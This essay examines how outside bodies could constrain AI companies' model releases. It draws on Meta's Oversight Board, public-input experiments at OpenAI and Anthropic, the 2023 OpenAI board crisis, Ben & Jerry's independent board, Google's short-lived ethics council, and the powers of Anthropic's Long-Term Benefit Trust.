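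The result changes again with the number of votes needed to block:

| Who can block a release | What the company can release | Who gets their first choice |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of the three groups | B | Operators |
| The operators alone | B | Operators |
| Any single group | Nothing | Small organisations |
| All three groups acting together | A | Customers |

Applying the 80% consent rule from India's land law here would in effect give each of the three groups a veto, because two out of three is only 67%.

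Schuett and colleagues mention quadratic voting, which takes account of how strongly members feel. Each member has a budget of credits, and the number of credits used on a question is the square of the number of votes cast on it, so ten votes use 100 credits. Members therefore save their votes for the questions that matter most to them.

If each group cast votes in proportion to its stake, B would beat A, the general release, by the operators' 11 votes to the customers' and small organisations' combined five. C would beat A by 12 to six, and B and C would tie at five each, so the circle would disappear. But Cohen and Suzor warn that this method doesn't restrain a majority that strongly favours harming a minority's interests.

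The company could set the voting rule before it knows what the next model can do, and change it only if the outside groups agree. This would stop anyone from choosing a rule to suit a particular release.

### What Meta's Oversight Board can decide

The fullest test of an outside board with binding powers comes from social media. In 2018, according to the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, Facebook faced widespread anger over its handling of users' data and its failure to deal with hate speech during the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar. The company, now called Meta, responded by creating a board of outside experts to review its decisions to remove posts or leave them up.

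Meta pays into a trust, whose trustees it appointed, and the trust funds a separate company that contracts with the members of the Oversight Board. In 2023 the board had 22 part-time members, who served three-year terms that could be renewed twice. The members choose new members, although anyone can suggest a candidate. Users can appeal to the board but can't elect or remove its members, so it is more like a trustee body with a narrow veto than direct representation.

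The Oversight Board's decisions about individual posts bind Meta. The board also recommends changes to Meta's general rules. Meta can disregard these recommendations, according to Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*, but it must respond to each one (Quartz, 2026).

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026) reports that the board has made more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta adopted about three-quarters of the recommendations in whole or in part. According to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), the company had responded to 326 recommendations by the end of 2025. The adoption rate is respectable, but it counts a small change in a notification the same as a major change of policy, and Meta might have made some of the changes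 anyway.

The board can hear only a tiny share of appeals. According to Social Media Today, it received almost 400,000 in 2023 and issued 53 decisions, or about one for every 7,500 appeals. It chooses cases that could affect many others, so the ratio understates its influence. The number of appeals would be a much smaller problem for AI models, because a company makes far fewer major releases than decisions about posts. Timing would be a bigger problem, because Meta can restore a post that it wrongly removed, but an AI company can't recover weights that it has published. A board that reviewed releases would therefore have to act before a release.

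In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed the company's rules on topics such as immigration. Meta's oversight board criticised the company in April for acting "hastily", according to CNA's *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*, but it couldn't reverse the change. An outside board at an AI company could have the same weakness if it could veto a release but not a change to the safety framework, because the company could then weaken the standard the board applied.

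Meta's funding also gives it influence over the Oversight Board. In 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, from unnamed sources, that the company had cut the board's funding, planned further cuts and might stop paying after 2028. Meta was also sending the board fewer cases. On 28 May, *Meta Reaffirms Commitment to Oversight Board with Additional Funding*, by the board's co-chair, Carozza, announced new money to keep the board running through 2028. He gave no figure, but Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* put the amount at $13 million, citing Reuters. In 2024, Meta had promised at least $30 million a year for three years.

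The trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take back what it has paid in. This protects members who rule against the company on a particular post. But Meta could still lose interest and stop paying, so members who want the board to survive have a reason not to annoy the company too much.

The Oversight Board has looked for work in AI. In July, Bell's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (2026) reported that the board was testing AI models on its own initiative and that no company besides Meta had publicly shown interest in working with it. On 1 October, the board addressed AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (Oversight Board, 2026).

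Yoshino and Lemos, both members of the board, argue that an AI company's equivalent would need irrevocable funding, fixed terms, members from around the world who can be removed only for cause, and published reasons for its decisions. They have an interest in spreading their own model, but the list addresses real weaknesses in earlier ethics boards. Google closed its council a week after announcing it, and nine of the eleven members of Axon's ethics board resigned when the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. But nothing on the list would let the infrastructure operators choose a member.

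### Asking the public to write a model's rules

OpenAI and Anthropic have experimented with public input on how their models should behave, rather than on whether to release them. In 2023 OpenAI offered ten $100,000 grants for teams to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. The teams tried methods such as online deliberation and representative panels. The results did not bind OpenAI, which decided what to use.

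The programme led OpenAI to set up a team in 2024 to collect public input and, in 2025, to ask about 1,000 people in several countries for their views on its models' behaviour. OpenAI then changed some passages of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should act. OpenAI chose the questions and decided which answers to adopt.

In 2023, Anthropic trained an experimental model on rules based on proposals from members of the public. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for its Claude models and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's researchers then merged similar statements and turned the popular ones into the set of principles used in training.

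The experiment showed that a company can turn public votes into training material, but it did not require Anthropic to use the results in its products. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disabled people's rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. It has since published a much longer constitution for Claude. Yoshino and Lemos cite a colleague's criticism that this constitution has no enforcement mechanism.

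These exercises gave people some influence over how a model answers questions, but none let participants decide that a company should delay a model's release or restrict who could use it. An infrastructure operator could have proposed that Claude refuse to help attackers, but not that Anthropic wait to release it until power companies had repaired their systems.

Cohen and Suzor think the company's control of the agenda is a general weakness of company-run participation. They cite research in which people who work on AI described narrow, rapid consultations held after the main choices had been made. Firms can also leave out the questions most likely to interfere with their commercial plans. By 2026 both companies had published detailed rules for approving a release, and neither set gave a public panel any part in the decision.

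### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could learn about a dangerous model long before the public did and would be harder to mislead than a panel that saw only a summary.

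Access does not make evaluators representatives, though. Their job is to find out what a model can do and whether the safeguards work. The infrastructure operators do not choose the evaluators and cannot dismiss them, and the pledge does not let the evaluators vote on a release on the operators' behalf. An evaluator might correctly report that a general release would endanger power grids and still have no view on how to weigh that danger against what the small organisations would lose from a vetted release.

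Ajmani and colleagues, who interviewed 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, describe meaningful participation as a ladder. People must first be informed, then be able to consent or refuse, and only then can they shape the outcome. Embedded evaluators could help inform the operators, but only if they are free to share some of what they learn with the operators and not just with management.

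Evaluators could be much more useful to outsiders if they worked with a panel that has a vote. They could examine the dangerous details and tell the panel whether the company's summary was accurate, how long repairs would take and which tests the company had skipped. Panel members would not need to see a working attack or be security experts. For this to work, the evaluators would need a right to speak to the panel without management's permission, and someone other than the company would have to choose and pay them.

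## Do these arrangements hold under pressure?

The infrastructure operators would most need an outside panel with a veto when the company badly wanted to release a model. A few boards have already tried to use their formal powers to serve a purpose other than profit, against opponents who had money, scarce skills or authority. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back within five days. Ben & Jerry's independent board spent years in court against its owner and ended up in a weaker position. Anthropic's trust has not yet had an open dispute with the founders.

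### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI. The nonprofit's board had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders. The nonprofit had no shareholders to vote the directors out. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary but had no seat on the board.

| Date | What happened |
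|---|---|
| Friday 17 November | Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. |
| Saturday 18 November | Investors and senior staff pressed the board to bring Altman back. |
| Sunday 19 November | Talks failed, and the board chose Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive. Late that night Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. |
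| Monday 20 November | Employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever. |
| Tuesday 21 November | Late in the evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board. |

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which later investigated the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, although Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. The dispute is therefore poor evidence of how a board would fare if it tried to stop a dangerous release, though it does show how hard it can be to enforce a lawful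 decision.

Microsoft's offer did most to change the directors' position. The letter said that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Without that promise, the directors could have held out and accepted that the company might shrink or collapse. Once the staff could move to Microsoft together, holding out would probably have sent the same people and research to a company whose directors had no duty to OpenAI's mission, so even a director who cared only about the mission had a reason to give in.

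OpenAI also depended on Microsoft's computers. The Harvard Law Review's 2025 chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* cites an interview in which Altman said that OpenAI's work would effectively be paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers.

The board may not have been bound to lose. In the comments on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, one reader points out that prediction markets often put the chance of Altman's quick return below 50% during those days, and thinks the dismissal could have worked in slightly different circumstances. Another replies that the traders may not have known how strong Microsoft's position was. The directors made their task harder by giving staff only a brief, vague explanation. If they had spoken to Microsoft earlier and prepared their case, they might have kept more of the staff on their side.

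### Whom did the staff represent?

More than 90% of OpenAI's employees signed the letter, so it was a good guide to what the staff wanted. They accused the directors of undermining the company's mission, which is to benefit all of humanity. But people outside OpenAI had not chosen the employees to speak for humanity and could not remove them if they did it badly.

The employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI paid them partly in equity, which most of them had few chances to sell. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts that after the dismissal, outside investors began to withdraw from a planned purchase of employees' equity and considered valuing their own stakes in the company at zero. In February 2024, with Altman back, employees could sell at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

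This does not prove that the signatories acted for money. Many admired Altman, distrusted directors who would not explain themselves, or feared that the company would fall apart. All of these motives led people to sign, so we can't tell from the number of signatures which mattered most.

The infrastructure operators could not have relied on the staff in any case. Employees who threaten to resign have no duty to consider what their demands would do to a power grid. In 2023 the staff used their bargaining power to remove directors whose legal duty was to a charitable purpose. They might use it another time to stop a reckless release, but the operators would have no say in how they used it.

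### Ben & Jerry's and its owners

Unilever, the consumer goods company, bought the American ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The sale agreement preserved a separate board with primary responsibility for the brand's social mission and integrity. Unilever ran the finances and operations, and chose the chief executive after consulting the board. Unilever could appoint only a minority of the directors, and the independent directors chose their own successors. The board was therefore a trustee body, like Anthropic's trust, but it had a contract that it could sue to enforce.

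For two decades the two sides mostly avoided open conflict. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. A year later Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to its local licensee, which could keep selling there. The board sued, but in August 2022 a federal judge refused to block the sale while the case continued, because the board had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. The parties settled in December.

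In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement by suppressing the brand's statements in support of Palestinians. In 2025 the board added a claim that Unilever had removed Ben & Jerry's chief executive because of the brand's activism, without the consultation the agreement required. Unilever disputed the board's allegations.

Unilever split off its ice-cream business in December 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which took over Ben & Jerry's and the dispute with its independent board. Magnum soon imposed a nine-year limit on service on the board, which made several directors ineligible, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. Magnum had also criticised the governance of the brand's charitable foundation, and Mittal rejected the criticism. Nine years is an ordinary limit, and the UK Corporate Governance Code treats longer service as a sign that a director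 may no longer be independent. But Magnum was the company that the board was supposed to restrain, and it imposed the limit in the middle of the dispute, removing people who had led the board's side.

Unilever got around the board's decision by selling the Israeli business to a buyer whom the decision did not bind. An AI company whose outside panel had vetoed a general release might similarly license the model to a partner that had never agreed to obey the panel. To protect the infrastructure operators, a veto would have to cover transfers of the model as well as the company's own releases.

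### Google's council of outsiders

Google's outside AI council had neither a contract nor a veto. On 26 March 2019 the company named eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI and related technologies. They included Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition for her removal, citing her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another appointee declined to serve. Google closed the council on 4 April, before it had met.

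The petitioners argued that AI could do particular harm to the groups whose rights James opposed, so they too were trying to speak for outsiders. Google's managers had wanted a range of political opinion, which is also a reasonable aim for a body that advises on the public's behalf. Neither the managers nor the employees had asked transgender people or immigrants to choose a member. If those groups had elected someone, Google would have found it harder to dismiss that person as its own mistake. Google faced some embarrassment but no legal penalty for closing the council.

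### Does "amoral drift" explain these cases?

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to give up their social commitments over time. They think it can happen even if shareholders care about other people. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a responsible company and raise its profits in a way that will do $1 billion of harm. A shareholder would gain $1,000 by accepting, and her decision has a one in ten million chance of determining whether the bid succeeds. The expected harm from accepting is $100, so she accepts, even though she gives harm to others the same weight as harm to herself. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bid succeeds.

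Directors who want to keep control can prevent such a bid by adopting the harmful strategy themselves. Many directors also believe their fiduciary duties require them to maximise shareholder value, so a company can drift into that strategy even without a bidder. Hart and Zingales suggest that founders can resist this drift by issuing shares with unequal voting rights or by setting up a self-appointing board like that of a charitable foundation.

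OpenAI and Anthropic both used protections of this kind. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these protected the companies against shareholders but not against "superstakeholders", its term for employees and suppliers who also have large stakes in future profits. An ordinary shareholder can only vote or sell, but a superstakeholder can withdraw something the company can't operate without, such as skilled staff or computing power. On this account, OpenAI's board lost to its employees and Microsoft even though it had no shareholders to fear.

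The theory fits OpenAI better than the other two cases. Ben & Jerry's board faced a single corporate owner that controlled the business, and no group of employees or suppliers forced it to retreat. Many of Google's staff owned shares, but their petition was about the treatment of minorities, and they had no obvious financial reason to sign it. Workers with equity can therefore bring down an oversight body for reasons unrelated to profit. Even at OpenAI, WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about safety, so it is doubtful that the board was defending safety against profit when it lost.

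*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* proposes changing what employees gain from risky decisions. A company could award staff more shares if it met safety targets over three years and fewer if accidents occurred, with an outside body such as Anthropic's trust judging the results. That might work for harms that appear quickly. But a researcher whose shares vest in three years would lose nothing if the harm appeared in ten, and applicants would dislike a longer vesting period. The proposal also depends on employees accepting these conditions when competitors offer equity without them.

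Anthropic's record is hard to classify. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement accusing Anthropic of retreating from its commitments while using its reputation for safety to win trust. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that Hart signed the statement. The signatories criticised the February change to Anthropic's pledge on pausing, a change the theory would predict.

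When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin published a similar list of complaints in the autumn, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded with a list of costly decisions the company had made. These included delaying its Mythos model, aggressively filtering out biological information, refusing to sell to companies based in China and clashing with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them. A company can break some promises and keep others even when doing so is costly, so neither list is enough to show whether Anthropic is drifting.

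### Is Anthropic's trust powerless?

In 2023 Anthropic's legal advisers wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. They called this "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that nobody can assess a failsafe without knowing how large the majority must be. If a few big investors could form that majority, they might never need to use this power, because trustees who expected to lose their authority would avoid provoking them.

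Anthropic's advisers justified the arrangement on the grounds that the trust was an experiment and investors needed some protection if it went wrong. The required majority would also grow over time, so that the commitment became firmer as the technology became more powerful. The design is sensible, but it doesn't answer the objection because the advisers did not publish the percentages.

Some readers of the critique thought "powerless" went too far. One compared the trust to an American president, who has considerable power even though Congress can override a veto with enough votes. He would call the trust powerless only if investors could easily stop it from doing its main job, for instance by a simple majority vote. Another reader suggested that Anthropic might be hiding terms that give the trust strong powers, because investors who had watched the dispute at OpenAI would be alarmed by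 a trust that could cause similar trouble.

Anthropic's listing has changed this argument. The critique concerned Amazon and Google, but their shares carry no general vote, while the founders now have 50.1% of the general votes. If the failsafe counts general votes, outside investors can't reach a supermajority without the founders. The trustees would then have less to fear from investors and more from the founders. But the failsafe might count votes differently. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported on 22 October that the trust's terms were still undisclosed. It also reported that the trust could block important company decisions, which would be a stronger power than choosing directors.

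The trust's appointments are easier to examine. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calculated that it should gain control of the board by 2025 at the latest, but in October 2026 one of its four seats was still vacant. According to loops, the trust's other directors were:

- Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix
- Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis
- Chris Liddell, a former White House official, whom loops identified as the trust's choice by elimination.

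The trustees had not replaced the fourth, Jay Kreps, even though Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

None of these three made his career in AI safety. Narasimhan knows an industry in which regulators decide whether a product is safe enough to sell. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to a Reuters story in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks well suited to corporate governance and not to AI safety. On this evidence, the operators could expect the trust's directors to run a careful process. It is unknown whether the directors would vote to stop a profitable release, because no such vote has become public.

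### What critics alleged in autumn 2026

The most serious criticism that autumn concerned the fourth seat. Anthropic states on the front page of its October filing that the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove its directors. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes an exception for the seventh director, whom the trust nominates but cannot appoint or remove without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

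Head Topics mostly rewrites other outlets' stories, but the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried supports its account. In The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), he says a founder-controlled committee can help overrule one of the trust's four appointments. He calls the trust's authority "watered down", but he doesn't think the changes fundamentally alter how Anthropic is governed.

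The exception matters most when a vote is close. The trust can fill three of the seven seats alone, and the founders' votes decide three others. If the seventh director sides with the founders on a release, the trust loses by four votes to three and can't replace that director unless the committee agrees. The founders also need the trust's nomination to install a seventh director, so each side can block the other's choice. The trust therefore has less power than the phrase "elects a majority of the board" implies, though more than its harshest critics suggest.

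A more widely read allegation came in mid-September, when the writer Kevin Bass claimed, in a post that drew almost five million views, that Anthropic's safety watchdog had a conflict of interest. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* makes clear that the watchdog was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and had nothing to do with the trust. Bass argued that the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps to fund foundations that support METR, which then reviews Anthropic's models favourably.

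Forbes estimated that the stake Moskovitz and his wife had donated was at most 0.8% of Anthropic, worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation. Moskovitz said that his foundation holds all the shares and that he gains nothing personally. The head of Coefficient Giving, one of the foundations in Bass's account, said it had not received the shares. METR refuses money from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models for testing.

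Protos did not check Bass's claims. Even if he traced the money correctly, that would show only a possible motive for bias. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR recently questioned the methods behind a risk report while agreeing that the risk was low, which is slight evidence against bias. Anyone who wants evaluators to advise an outside panel should still ask who pays them, including through foundations. Anthropic's trustees own none of its stock, so this complaint does not apply directly to them.

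### Employees without a vote

Employees have also tried to influence the pace of AI development. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, let employees express their views but gave them no vote, and it did not oblige managers to act. The Irish Times reported that when Anthropic listed its shares in November, some of its staff were calling on it to train new models more slowly.

OpenAI's staff had no vote in 2023 either, yet they got what they wanted within two days. They had asked for something the board could do immediately, and Microsoft was ready to employ them if the board refused. Employees who want their company to slow down are in a weaker position. If they resign, the employers most eager to hire them are competitors, which would use their skills to move faster. Their managers can also reply that one company can't slow the whole industry.

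After July, managers accepted more scrutiny, but there is little sign that employees' appeals persuaded them to slow down. Amodei's September essay used almost the same words as the letter's title. He also committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. But Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's October filing that the company will not slow down alone. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn, although the model's poor test results would explain the decision without any pressure from employees.

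### When a formal right survived

| Body | Its formal right | What its opponents controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | To dismiss the chief executive | The staff's labour and Microsoft's computers | The right survived, but three of the four directors who used it left |
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | To protect the social mission, and to sue | The business, the chief executive's job and, later, who could serve on the board | The board survived, with rules its owner had changed |
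| Google's council | To give advice | The council's existence | Google closed it |
| Anthropic's trust | To elect and remove directors | Consent for one of its four seats | No open dispute so far |

In these cases, the formal rights outlasted the people who used them. The OpenAI nonprofit still appoints the company's directors, partly because two attorneys general insisted on this in 2025, but no public official had protected the individual directors in 2023. Ben & Jerry's board could at least go to court, but Unilever completed the Israeli sale before a judge heard the case, and Unilever's successor could change the board's membership while litigation continued. An outside body is safer if the company can't change its membership during a dispute and disputed transactions have to wait for a ruling.

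It also needs the cooperation of people who could keep its decision from having any effect. OpenAI's directors tried to remove a leader whom most of the staff would have followed out of the company, taking much of its value with them. The infrastructure operators would want only to delay the release of one finished model. Employees who objected could resign, but they could not lawfully take the model's weights, and a new employer would need months and a great deal of computing power to build an equivalent. The delay would be much harder to defend if a competitor already had such a model.

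Anthropic will face this kind of conflict under greater financial pressure than before, because it expects to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in its first two years as a listed company. A technology policy scholar at Cornell University says in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Investors do not seem to expect that test soon. A former Anthropic engineering leader told The Irish Times that investment managers had called him repeatedly before the share sale but asked few questions about how the company is governed.
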